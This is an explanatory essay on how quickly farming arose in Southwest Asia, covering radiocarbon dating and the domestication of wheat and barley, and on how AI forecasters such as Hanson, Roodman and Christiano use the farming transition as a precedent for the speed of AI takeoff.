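# How Abrupt Was the Neolithic Transition to Farming? The Archaeological Record and Its Use as a Precedent for AI Takeoff

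## What was the Neolithic transition, and what would make it abrupt?

The Neolithic transition was the change from living on wild plants and animals to living on farmed ones. It happened first in Southwest Asia, in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of hills and river valleys that runs north from Israel, Palestine and Jordan through Syria and southern Turkey and then south-east into Iraq and Iran. Around 10,000 BCE, people there hunted, fished and gathered. By about 6000 BCE, many of them lived in villages and ate mainly wheat, barley, lentils, peas and the meat of sheep, goats, cattle and pigs. Farming also arose in other parts of the world, in some cases independently of Southwest Asia.

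Textbooks often call the change the Neolithic Revolution, partly because cities, states and writing came later and drew on the surplus that farmers produced. The name suggests a quick change. Whether it was quick now matters outside archaeology too, because some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the rise of farming as an earlier case of the human economy suddenly growing faster. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of the change is timed and what it is compared with.

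### Southwest Asia from the last foragers to the first potters

Archaeologists divide these millennia into periods by the things people made. The table gives the usual sequence for the Levant, which runs from the eastern Mediterranean coast inland to the Euphrates. The Natufian dates come from *The Natufian Epipalaeolithic and Pre-Pottery Neolithic in the desert of northern Arabia* (Shipton, Guagnin and colleagues, 2026). The others come from *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies* (Borrell, Junno and Barceló, 2015).

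| Period | Approximate dates (BCE) | How people got their food |
|---|---|---|
| Natufian | 12,600–9500 | Hunting and gathering |
| Pre-Pottery Neolithic A (PPNA) | North 10,250–8850; south 9650–8550 | Mostly wild food, with the first cultivation |
| Pre-Pottery Neolithic B (PPNB) | North 8850–6950; south 8550–6450 | Domesticated cereals and pulses, then domesticated herds |
| Pottery Neolithic | North from 6950; south from 6450 | Farming and herding |

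The labels describe tools, buildings and pots, and are an unreliable guide to diet. At Sahout, a site in the desert of northern Arabia, Shipton and colleagues found small Natufian-style blades in a layer about 13,500 years old. The people who left them hunted gazelle and moved often. Natufians farther north gathered wild cereals, and some lived for long stretches in hamlets of huts with stone foundations, well before anyone farmed.

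A cold, dry spell ended around 9600 BCE, and the warmer, wetter climate that followed probably made food plants easier to find. PPNA villagers began to tend some of these plants while still hunting and gathering. Borrell and colleagues report that many researchers date the first cultivation in the northern Levant to about 9500 BCE, at sites such as Jerf el Ahmar on the Euphrates, and the first cereals of domesticated form to about 8250 to 8050 BCE. They date full farming of domesticated cereals and pulses to roughly 8000 BCE. Villages also grew. The earlier ones on the middle Euphrates covered one to four hectares, while several founded after 7850 BCE covered five to twelve.

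The same study gives a reason not to draw a smooth line through these points. It combined 450 radiocarbon dates from the region and found very few between about 8250 and 7850 BCE. Almost none of the older villages lasted through the gap, and nearly all the later ones stood in new places. The dip in dates could merely reflect where excavators chose to dig, but house plans, village layout and the way people struck flint blades also changed across the gap, which makes a real break more likely. The villagers who first cultivated cereals on the middle Euphrates may therefore have had little connection to the later villagers who lived by farming them.

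### Cultivation, domestication and agriculture

Most arguments about the speed of the transition go wrong when they confuse cultivation, domestication and agriculture. Cultivation is tilling, sowing, weeding or otherwise managing plants, whether or not the plants have changed. Domestication is genetic change in a plant or animal population under human management, often until it can no longer reproduce well without people. Agriculture, or farming, is an economy in which domesticated plants or animals supply most of the food.

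Wheat shows the difference between the first two. An ear of wild wheat falls apart when it ripens and scatters its seed, while a domesticated ear stays whole until someone threshes it, a trait called non-shattering. A family could sow wild wheat every year for a lifetime, and its fields would still hold wild wheat. Archaeologists call growing wild plants in this way pre-domestication cultivation.

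The gap between early management and physical change is just as clear in animals. Borrell and colleagues put the first management of sheep, goats, cattle and pigs in the Levant between about 9050 and 8050 BCE, and clear changes in the animals' bodies only between about 7550 and 7050 BCE. They add that such changes may be an indirect and late sign of domestication, so the true interval between management and domestication is uncertain. Frieman (2020) points out in *'Revolutions So Remote'* that genetic and plant evidence indicates people in many places took up cultivation, and sometimes dropped it, before a farming economy developed.

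*Human-Plant Coevolution* (Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues, 2022) makes the separation explicit in a computer model with one population of people and one of plants. At each step, the number of people changes by *rH*(1 − *H*/*K*), where *H* is the present population, *r* its natural growth rate and *K* the number the land can support. *K* is the sum of what the plants provide and what all other resources provide. The plants follow the same rule with their own limit, which rises when people clear and protect the ground where the plants grow, until the suitable land runs out. Each population also contains types that range from least to most useful to the other population, and selection changes their proportions.

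The model times the shift in human behaviour and the shift in the plants separately, and the two need not coincide. It is theoretical and not fitted to any particular site, so it cannot show how far apart the two shifts were in the Levant. It does show that we need separate evidence, beyond the date of domesticated wheat, to tell when villagers depended on it.

Some of the disagreement over the Levant is about these terms. Researchers who favour a long domestication interpret the PPNA plant remains as evidence of cultivation, which would mean that people cultivated plants for well over a thousand years before domesticated cereals appeared. Their opponents interpret the same remains as evidence of heavier harvesting by foragers, and argue that people then domesticated the crops deliberately and quickly.

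### How archaeologists put dates on the change

Nearly all the dates above come from radiocarbon dating. Every living thing takes in carbon, a tiny share of which is the radioactive form carbon-14. The intake stops at death, and the carbon-14 then decays by half about every 5,730 years. A barley grain that burned 10,000 years ago still holds about 30 percent of its original carbon-14, so a laboratory can work out its age by measuring how much is left.

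That raw age needs correcting because the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied. For the period when farming began, raw ages are roughly a thousand years too young. Laboratories therefore calibrate them against tree rings and other material of independently known age. Archaeologists usually give the result in calibrated years before present ("cal BP"), with the present fixed at 1950, so 10,000 cal BP is about 8050 BCE.

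A good radiocarbon measurement on a sample of this age has a laboratory error of perhaps 30 to 50 years either way. Calibration often widens that to a range of one or more centuries, because the calibration curve has flat stretches where samples of different ages give nearly the same reading. One flat stretch falls close to the beginning of the PPNA, when the first signs of cultivation appear. Within such a range, a change that took 50 years may look the same as one that took 200.

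A dated object also may not belong to the layer around it. One layer at Sahout held a bone about 8,900 years old and a tooth about 6,400 years old. Shipton and colleagues conclude that either one of them had got into the layer from elsewhere or wind erosion had merged two occupations. Where an excavator finds nothing organic to date, other dating methods can be much less precise. Luminescence dating, which estimates when sunlight last reached grains of sand, gave a deeper layer at the same site an age of 10,300 years, plus or minus 1,100. That margin could span most of the PPNA.

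Plant remains survive by accident, because in most soils seeds and stems rot within a few years unless fire has turned them to charcoal. Foods that people parched or cooked near a hearth therefore turn up far more often than foods they ate raw, and a store that burned down may contribute more grain than a century of ordinary meals. Leafy plants and soft roots seldom leave anything recognisable. Fire also destroys light chaff more readily than dense grain, which matters because the clearest evidence of non-shattering is in the chaff, on the small joints where the ear breaks apart. Angourakis and colleagues describe the whole body of evidence as biased and fragmentary because of such losses.

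Gaps of this kind can make the change look faster or slower than it was. If the first few domesticated plants in a field left no trace, the change will seem to start too late and finish too quickly. Later grain that has slipped down into older layers will make it seem to start too early and last too long.

### Where the word "revolution" comes from

The phrase "Neolithic Revolution" goes back to the Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe's *Man Makes Himself* (1936), a short history of early humanity for general readers. Childe had already called the beginning of farming a revolution in a more scholarly book two years earlier, as Frieman notes, but the 1936 book brought the idea to a wide audience. *Man Makes Himself* set out three great changes: the Neolithic, the urban and the industrial. The article *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe* traces the scheme's revolutionary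 structure to Marxist dialectical materialism.

He used the Industrial Revolution as his model. He plotted estimates of Britain's population and pointed out that the line ran almost straight until 1750 and then turned sharply upward. He proposed that earlier revolutions would show the same "upward kink in the population curve". This test identifies a revolution by the population growth that followed it, so it doesn't show how long the revolution itself took.

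Childe's account was more gradual than his phrase "Neolithic Revolution" suggests. He wrote that people gained control over nature in gradual steps, and that grain and milk began as supplements to a diet of game, fish, berries and nuts. He called the revolution "not a catastrophe, but a process", and the climax of a long development. He explained that he presented it as a single event because archaeology could recognise only the result and could not directly observe the steps before it.

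He did not estimate how long the process took, and in 1936 he could hardly have done so. In his note on chronology, he called dates before 3000 BCE "just guesses", and radiocarbon dating was not developed until the 1940s. He dated the oldest farming villages to perhaps 7,000 years ago, which now looks about 3,000 years too recent.

He did think the growth that followed was fast. He held that the human species began to multiply quickly only after the first revolution, "but immediately thereafter". His strongest figure was a count of skeletons. Europe had yielded several hundred times as many from the New Stone Age as from the whole of the Old, though the New had lasted less than a hundredth as long. This comparison surely overstates the growth, because older bones have had far longer to decay, and farmers who buried their dead in cemeteries made them much easier to find.

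### Four measures of speed

Besides Childe's kink, at least three other things can be timed. One is the domestication of a crop, which runs from the first cultivation of a wild plant to the point where domesticated forms make up nearly all of the harvest. The evidence is botanical, mainly chaff and grain size. Neither the start nor the end is sharply defined, and an estimate may change by centuries depending on whether it ends with the first non-shattering ears or the last shattering ones.

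A community's time to depend on farmed food is the interval between its first cultivated or herded food and the point when such food supplies most of its diet. Archaeologists estimate it from the proportions of wild and domesticated seeds and animal bones at a site, and from chemical traces of diet in human skeletons. The interval can be long even when the crop is fully domesticated, because people may grow a little wheat for generations while still living mainly by hunting and fishing.

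Farming could spread slowly across a continent and still arrive suddenly in each valley, so its abruptness depends on what is measured. One measure is the speed of its spread across a region, in kilometres per year. Another is the number of years between the last foragers and the first farmers in one place. Childe already had both in view. He thought that farming reached Britain and Belgium perhaps 3,000 years after Egypt, but he also remarked that the great stone tombs of early farmers spread across Denmark and its neighbours within a few centuries.

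The time population growth takes to change is the most abstract of the four, because it measures a change in a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a population of foragers grows by 0.01 percent a year and a population of farmers by 0.1 percent. The foragers double in about 6,900 years and the farmers in about 690. If the rate jumped from the lower figure to the higher overnight, the population would be only about 10 percent larger a century later. People living through an abrupt change in growth can therefore fail to notice it, and so can an archaeologist whose dates are accurate only to within a century or two.

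Whether any of these intervals seems long or short depends on what it is compared with. On the longer reading, the transition in the northern Levant ran from cultivation in about 9500 BCE to established farming by about 8000 BCE. That is slow in calendar years. It took some sixty generations, about as long as the time from the fall of the western Roman Empire to the present, and people may not have noticed a revolution at any point. But our species had by then lived from wild food for something like 300,000 years. The same fifteen centuries are half of one percent of that span, and would look like a step on a graph of the whole period.

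Whether the transition looks abrupt depends on what it is compared with. The Natufian lasted about 3,100 years, and a change of 1,500 years does not look sudden beside it. People who forecast from past economic growth prefer to compare a transition with the time the older economy took to double. At the illustrative growth rate of 0.01 percent a year, the change in the Levant took a little over a fifth of one doubling time, which is fairly abrupt. If forager populations had grown by 0.05 percent a year, they would have doubled in about 1,400 years, which is less time than the transition took. Nobody has directly measured how fast forager populations grew.

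## Why do some AI forecasters treat the rise of farming as a sharp break?

Forecasters who call the rise of farming abrupt usually have in mind a graph of world output, usually Robin Hanson's. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first outlined the idea that long-term growth looks like a sequence of "exponential growth modes" in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short message to an online mailing list. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, so that its doubling time stays the same. He thought the current mode, with a doubling time of 15 years, might give way to a faster one within the next 50 years or so.

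Hanson (2000) sets out the full argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised several times up to December 2000. The May 2000 version has a complete set of fitted values, and later writers on AI have repeated several of them.

### Two million years of output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson relied on estimates, mostly from DeLong (1998), a series by the economist Brad DeLong that runs from one million BCE to the present. DeLong multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of output per person, which for early periods he inferred from how fast population was growing. That inference works only if most people live near subsistence, so that any gain in output soon leads to more people. For the years since 1800, DeLong "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied output per person by a further factor of four to allow for goods that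 did not exist before then.

Hanson kept DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE onward and replaced everything earlier with two estimates: about ten thousand people around two million BCE, and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The resulting series has 54 points, each giving the number of people the world's output could have supported at subsistence level.

Nearly all the evidence for how fast the economy grew before farming comes from those two early points. They give only an average rate of about nine doublings in two million years. If foragers had already begun to multiply faster in the last 50,000 years before farming, two points could not show it, and the break at farming would look bigger than it was.

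### A sum of modes, and a more flexible formula

Hanson's first model treats world output as the sum of several growth modes, each growing at its own fixed rate. The slowest mode dominates at first because the faster ones start out tiny, and then each faster one overtakes in turn. His fit with four modes has an average error of 1.8 percent. In this fit, hunting doubles every 230,000 years, while farming doubles every 860 years and becomes the largest mode in 4700 BCE. A mode that doubles every 58 years overtakes farming in 1730, and one that doubles every 15 years becomes the largest in 1903.

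The 58-year mode corresponds to nothing obvious in history. Hanson concluded that it was there only because a plain sum could not otherwise reproduce a transition as slow as the industrial one. He therefore tried a formula that economists use to combine inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is the CES power. When a is 1, the formula reduces to the plain sum. As a grows without limit, C becomes the larger of x and y, and growth switches to the new rate the moment y overtakes x. As a shrinks towards zero, the switch takes longer and longer, without limit. Hanson used one power to join hunting to farming and another to join the result to industry. The results of the May 2000 fit follow.

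| Mode | Doubling time | Dominates from | Doublings of output | CES power of the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | none fitted |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The model now used three modes instead of four. It still had eight free parameters, and its average error fell slightly, to 1.7 percent.

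Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth because of the powers in the last column. A power above 1 means that the two modes substitute for each other, and a power below 1 means that they complement each other. He found substitution natural for hunting and farming, which competed for the same land and labour. Farming and industry, he suggests, were complements because better farming released workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farming.

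The industrial figure is hard to take literally, however. With a power of 0.094, total output is about 1,600 times either term when the two are equal, so the terms can't be two sectors whose outputs add up to the total. Hanson has a related doubt, which is that if industry overtakes the old mode only in 2020, much of the modern non-farm economy must belong to the "old" mode.

### How long "sharp" lasts

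Hanson attaches no number of years to "sharp" or "smooth", but his formula implies one. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Both modes grow exponentially, so the ratio of y^a to x^a also grows exponentially, at a rate of a times the difference between the two growth rates. The weight therefore follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path from 0 to 1. It passes 10 percent when the ratio is 1/9, and 90 percent when the ratio is 9, so the ratio has to rise 81-fold in between. The time this takes is

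T = ln(81) / (a × difference in growth rates)

A 909-year doubling time is a growth rate of about 0.0763 percent a year, and a 224,000-year doubling time is about 0.0003 percent. The difference between these rates, written as a decimal, is 0.000759. Multiplying it by a power of 2.4 and dividing the result into 4.394, the natural logarithm of 81, gives about 2,400 years. Industry's 6.3-year doubling time is a growth rate of 11 percent a year, and the same calculation with a power of 0.094 gives about 430 years.

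The farming transition, which Hanson calls sharp, is more than five times as long as the industrial transition, which he calls smooth. Centred on his crossing dates, the first runs from about 6050 to 3650 BCE, and the second from the early 1800s to the 2230s. His labels make sense only if the length of each transition is compared with the doubling times of the economies before and after it. The farming transition took about 1 percent of a hunting doubling time, and the industrial one takes nearly half of a farming doubling time. The farming transition lasted a little over two and a half farming doubling times, while the industrial one lasts about 68 industrial doubling times.

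Even the 2,400-year figure depends heavily on the choice of formula. The plain sum, in which the power is always 1, fits the series almost as well. With its doubling times of 860 and 230,000 years, the same calculation gives a changeover of about 5,500 years. The 54 points therefore give little reason to prefer the shorter figure.

The changeover also leaves out the long period when farming was growing but still small. Suppose that a farming economy with a 900-year doubling time starts as 1 percent of world output, and that the hunting economy around it hardly grows. To match the hunting economy, farming must grow 99-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 6,000 years. After 3,000 years, it still makes up only about 9 percent of the total. Total output would therefore barely change for millennia and then accelerate markedly, although farming grew at a constant rate throughout. For a given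 starting share, this delay depends only on the gap between the two growth rates, not on the CES power. A high power keeps the new mode's effect on total growth small until shortly before it takes over.

Hanson remarks that populations living on domesticated food seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before his transition date. Yet his fitted farming term, projected backward, falls to 1/99 of the hunting term in about 10,900 BCE. That is in the Natufian, more than a thousand years before the first cultivation that archaeologists report on the Euphrates. Hanson says he means "hunting" and "farming" broadly, and settled foragers might count as farmers in that sense, but the curve cannot date when people began raising crops.

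### What Hanson expected next

Hanson used past transitions as samples to guess at the next one. The economy doubled about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 144 times faster under industry than under farming. He got a third ratio by comparing hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains before humans, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. If a new mode of growth were faster than industry by one of these three factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

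Hanson's estimates of when the industrial mode would end varied with the method. If it lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote. Counting the doublings of each mode's own term in his model gave 2067 and 2075, and comparisons with brain growth gave 2072 or 2120.

The sharpness of the farming transition matters a great deal here. Suppose the next growth mode had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. By the formula for T, growth would take about three years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the way to the new rate if the transition were as smooth as the industrial one, but only about six weeks if it were as sharp as the farming one.

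Hanson used the smoother case for his illustrations, including a year-by-year example in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that the programmer Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. World growth in the example is 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. Hanson suggested that machines able to do almost everything people can do might cause such growth, since about 70 percent of world income pays for human labour. He expected these machines to come from scanning human brains and simulating them on computers, because he thought progress in writing intelligent software was too slow.

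He cautioned that the forecast holds only if one takes the sequence of modes seriously and the next transition resembles the earlier ones, and that the economy may already be near a limit on growth that rules out faster modes. He also tested his models by refitting them to data up to 1900. The plain sum then forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES model, which he preferred, forecast only a 22-fold rise because it put the industrial crossing at about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that its dates were less reliable than its growth rates.

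The May 2000 fit implies that world output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by the conventional measure it doubled. Hanson's series grows faster than the conventional one because it includes an allowance for new kinds of goods, though this probably explains only part of the gap.

The choice of formula affects the forecast as much as it affects the length of the transition. The CES model treats the industrial speed-up as one large jump. The plain sum splits it into two smaller jumps, and if the next jump matched the smaller one, the new doubling time would be about four years. Depending on which past jump is repeated, the sum gives doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. The 1998 message gave a similar range, from one month to four years.

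Hanson's wording also became less confident during 2000. In the May text, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" the change within a century. The December abstract still combined three modes in the CES form and described the transition to industry as the smoother one, but there Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

In another essay, Hanson had argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer, and that a single new technology was unlikely to push it quickly into very high growth. Finney asked how this fitted with a new growth mode arriving through computing. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people who heard it would be dead before anyone could check it.

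### Growth without modes

Hyperbolic growth is the main rival account. Its growth rate rises smoothly as the economy gets larger, so history needs no separate modes and farming no special place. The usual equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is output or population, s is a constant and B is the scale effect. If B is zero, growth is ordinary exponential growth. If B is positive, every increase in size raises the growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer gave this an economic basis in 1993, working with population as his measure of scale. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the land support more people, and the larger population has more ideas still.

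David Roodman, then a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended the approach to world output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He added random shocks to the equation, so that an epidemic or a bad climate could delay growth by centuries, and estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05.

Without the shocks, the arithmetic is simple. The solution is

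y = (s × B × (t* − t))^(−1/B)

and y becomes infinite at the date t*. Each doubling of y multiplies the time remaining before t* by 2^(−B), which is 0.68 when B is 0.55. Each doubling therefore takes about a third less time than the one before. Roodman's median date for infinity is 2047, so an economy on this path in 10,000 BCE would take about 3,800 years to double, then 2,600, then 1,800. Growth speeds up all the way through the Neolithic, but at no point does it break with what came before. Plotted with both output and the time remaining on logarithmic scales, the path is a straight line, and on Roodman's graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" around it.

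Roodman does not take infinite output literally, since it would break the laws of physics. He thinks the estimate may point to much greater output, with AI as the likeliest cause, or to a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. Raising or lowering the historical figures by their estimated uncertainty moved the projected date only to 2043 or 2050.

Hanson had also tried fitting a hyperbola. His best one reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, far worse than his sequence of growth modes. But the modes were expected to fit more closely, because those models had eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. Roodman raised a more basic problem in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. If an analyst calls every departure from a curve "error" without saying how the errors arise, any curve will fit. Roodman's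 own model does specify how they arise, and most of the historical figures since 10,000 BCE fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. In one version of his paper's abstract, he names the growth surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades as periods that fit less well.

Whether a single hyperbolic growth law can account for the rise of farming depends on where the data begin. Roodman's preferred estimate starts in 10,000 BCE, just before the first cultivation, so it includes no earlier growth rate to compare with farming's. He also tried a longer series with three earlier points, back to one million BCE. That fit implied a 97.8 percent chance that the human economy would never take off, and its simulated paths from the earliest point conflicted with those from the latest. Roodman attributes these poor results partly to language, which he thinks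 changed how people shared ideas some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and he drops the early points mainly for that reason. He may well be right, but that would mean that one smooth law does not cover all of human history and that at least one break came before farming.

The two accounts differ less than they appear to over the millennia after farming began. Hanson's model gives about four doublings of output between 3650 BCE and 1 CE, compared with a little under three for the simple hyperbola, which leaves them a factor of about 2.4 apart by the end of the period. The figures needed to choose between them are uncertain by 100 percent in 10,000 BCE and 75 percent in 1 CE, according to the estimate Roodman uses.

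### How the two accounts entered the AI debate

In 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having limited effects to transforming the world economy. They wrote mainly in blog posts, which were later published as a book. Hanson's first post suggested that groups of tools that help to improve one another sometimes reach conditions especially favourable to mutual improvement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies and no single moment when it happened, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years.

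Hanson, then, was citing farming as a precedent for gradual change, though his own model made it the sharp transition. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, he described history as a series of "abrupt, seemingly unheralded transitions". The two descriptions are compatible because a change can be quick compared with the growth modes before and after it and still take millennia. The change in his model also comes from a whole economy, not from one inventor or village.

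Yudkowsky objected to the choice of comparison in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which quotes Hanson's claim that faster growth modes had appeared "with little warning" only a few times, at the origins of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Another writer had grouped belief in a coming AI "singularity" with past beliefs in a coming new world, all of which were false. The two groupings give different forecasts, and forecasting from past cases provides no rule for choosing between them. Yudkowsky called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis".

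Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took the gradualist side and relied on the hyperbolic account. His short post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first five took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. He wrote that this history strongly influenced his view of the future. The later doublings fit a hyperbola less well. Those that ended in 1960, 1975 and 1995 took 20, 15 and 20 years, and the next had already taken more than 20 when he wrote the post.

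According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Smooth hyperbolic growth always meets this condition. Hanson's 2004 example is a borderline case. If growth in 2041 is 6.5 percent, as he implies, output rises by a factor of 1.97 over the four years from 2041 to 2044, and then by a factor of 2.5 in 2045 alone. So a transition that Hanson called gradual falls almost exactly on the line between Christiano's slow takeoff and a fast one. A transition as sharp as Hanson's farming transition would be over in weeks and would count as fast by any of these standards.

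The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Hanson's numbers to more readers on the second page of *Superintelligence* (2014). He gives the same three doubling times as the May 2000 fit and the extrapolation to a doubling about every two weeks. Bostrom's modest point, as summarized in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, is that growth has sped up unevenly, perhaps when farming and industry arose, so large changes in the growth rate are plausible.

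Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, relied more on the hyperbolic account. On his blog, Cold Takes, he argued that this could be the most important century in history, citing Roodman's projection and the feedback loop behind it, in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. In the post *A note on historical economic growth*, he considered whether his argument would hold if past growth turned out to be a series of separate modes. He thought Hanson's extrapolation would then be a reasonable best guess, though he saw no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern. In his view, either history was a reason to reject the claim that steady recent growth makes an AI-driven explosion too unlikely to take seriously, but his case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rest on modes. He also allowed that better data might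 show a mixture of the two.

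## How long did it take to domesticate a wild cereal?

Archaeologists can date changes in wheat and barley from burnt fragments, because charring often preserves the joint that domestication altered. They now have enough of these joints from several crops to estimate that the change took thousands of years. Botanists once expected a century or two, and field experiments still suggest that wild wheat could have changed that fast.

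### Why wild ears fall apart

An ear of wheat or barley is a row of spikelets, small husked units that hold the grain, along a jointed stem called the rachis. In a wild plant, a layer of weak cells forms at each joint. As the ear ripens and dries, these layers break and the spikelets drop off, usually from the top down. Their long bristles help them work into the soil. A plant whose ears stayed whole would leave its grain exposed to birds or drop it in one crowded clump, so these non-shattering plants stay very rare in wild stands.

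Two neighbouring genes, BTR1 and BTR2 (short for "brittle rachis"), control the weak layer. Mutations in these genes stopped wheat and barley from shattering, according to *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, a 2026 study of early sites in Jordan. In barley, a fault in either gene is enough to make the joint tough. The fault is recessive, so a plant shows the trait only when both its copies of the gene carry it. This would hide a new mutation for a long time in a species that crossed freely, but wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves. Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017) assume a self-fertilisation rate of 98 percent in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*. When a plant with one faulty copy fertilises itself, a quarter of its offspring have two, and after a few generations nearly every descendant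 has either two faulty copies or none.

Harvesting can reverse the wild type's advantage. Suppose a family cuts a field of wild barley when half the grain has fallen. They gather half the grain of each ordinary plant but all the grain of a rare non-shattering one. If they sow next year's field only from this harvest, the rare type will be almost twice as common in the new crop. This happens even if nobody notices the rare plants or wants more of them. Botanists call it unconscious selection, a broader use of Darwin's term.

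The joint also shows which type of plant it came from. A wild spikelet that has dropped naturally has a smooth scar where the weak layer parted, while threshing a domesticated ear leaves a rough, torn break. Both marks can survive burning, so an archaeologist with a microscope can count them and work out what share of the ears was non-shattering. Some fragments are too worn to classify, and wild ears also tear if people cut them green. Allaby and colleagues therefore left out the doubtful wheat and barley fragments and the remains of rice harvested unripe. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, raise the deeper objection that a single wheat plant may bear both kinds of spikelet.

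### The experiments that made it look quick

The best evidence for a fast change comes from a 1990 study by the archaeobotanist Gordon Hillman and the plant scientist Stuart Davies. They treated living crops of wild-type cereals as an early farmer might have, and measured how strongly each harvesting method favoured non-shattering plants. They then put these measurements, along with other features of early husbandry, into a mathematical model of a sown field. In the model, einkorn and emmer (two early kinds of wheat) and barley could become completely domesticated within 200 years, and perhaps within 20 to 30, without conscious selection.

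These figures hold only if farmers harvested the crop when it was partly or nearly ripe. Green ears have not begun to shed, so harvesting them collects all the grain of both types and favours neither. Farmers also had to cut the ears or uproot the plants, because beating ripe ears over a basket collects the loosest grain, which favours the wild type. In some cases they may also have had to move to fresh ground, since grain that falls in an old plot sprouts there the next year and is nearly all wild.

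Domestication could also have been delayed at the start. Hillman and Davies discussed the possibility that if only one plant in 100,000 was non-shattering, a small plot might hold none, and its owners could harvest in the right way for years without effect. They did not observe a wild crop becoming domesticated, so their shortest figures are estimates of how quickly a field could change once it held the mutants and its owners used suitable methods every year.

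### From a small advantage to a number of years

The selection coefficient, *s*, links the experiments to the excavated remains. It measures how many more descendants one type leaves than the other in each generation. If *s* is 0.05, equal numbers of shattering and non-shattering plants leave 100 and 105 descendants respectively. The plants mostly fertilise themselves, so the two types behave almost like separate strains. If *p* is the non-shattering share of the crop, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by a factor of 1 + *s* each year, and the logarithm of the odds therefore rises by about *s* a year.

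The share follows the same S-shaped curve as Hanson's transitions, and the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent is

t ≈ ln(81) / s ≈ 4.4 / s

The middle of the change takes about 90 years with an *s* of 0.05 and about 1,500 years with an *s* of 0.003. The table's values are illustrative, and its last column starts from one plant in 100,000, the share that Allaby and colleagues assume for a new mutation.

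| Advantage *s* | Years from 10% to 90% | Years from 1 in 100,000 to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,400 | 16,100 |
| 0.003 | 1,500 | 5,400 |
| 0.005 | 880 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 330 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 170 |

To go from one plant in 100,000 to 99 percent in 25 years, the odds have to grow by about 90 percent every year, which is close to the example in which half the grain falls before the harvest. The fastest result from 1990 therefore requires harvesting so late that a great deal of food is lost. The same change over 200 years requires an *s* of about 0.08, which a family could produce by losing only 7 or 8 percent of the wild grain before cutting and taking all its seed from the harvest.

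Most of the estimates that Allaby and colleagues made from excavated cereals are between 0.001 and 0.005. A value of 0.003 is in the middle of that range, while 0.05 is about ten times their highest estimates.

### What excavators counted

*How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, published by Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox in 2006, reported the count that did most to undermine the fast view. They examined 804 fragments of wheat ears from four ancient villages in south-eastern Turkey and northern Syria, according to *Early farmers took time to tame wheat* (Bower, 2006). The oldest village, first occupied about 10,200 years ago, had no domesticated wheat. A village about 9,250 years old had a little, and two younger ones had progressively more. Tanno and Willcox dated the first non-shattering wheat to about 9,500 years ago and found that shattering wheat was still common in cultivated fields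 about 7,500 years ago.

By their dates, the two types grew side by side for about 2,000 years. Bower says the whole change took roughly 3,000 years, but he dates the youngest village to 6,500 years ago, which would make it closer to 3,700. Four villages are also little evidence for a regional history, and differences between them may reflect local habits as well as the passage of time.

In 2011, the evolutionary geneticist Michael Purugganan and the archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller used data on 11 species from 60 sites to measure how quickly non-shattering spread and seed size increased. They found rates no faster than those of wild species under natural selection, which surprised people who had assumed that selection by farmers was unusually strong. However, Allaby and colleagues point out that these estimates fitted one constant rate to each crop, so they would not have detected a short burst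 of rapid change within a long period of slow change.

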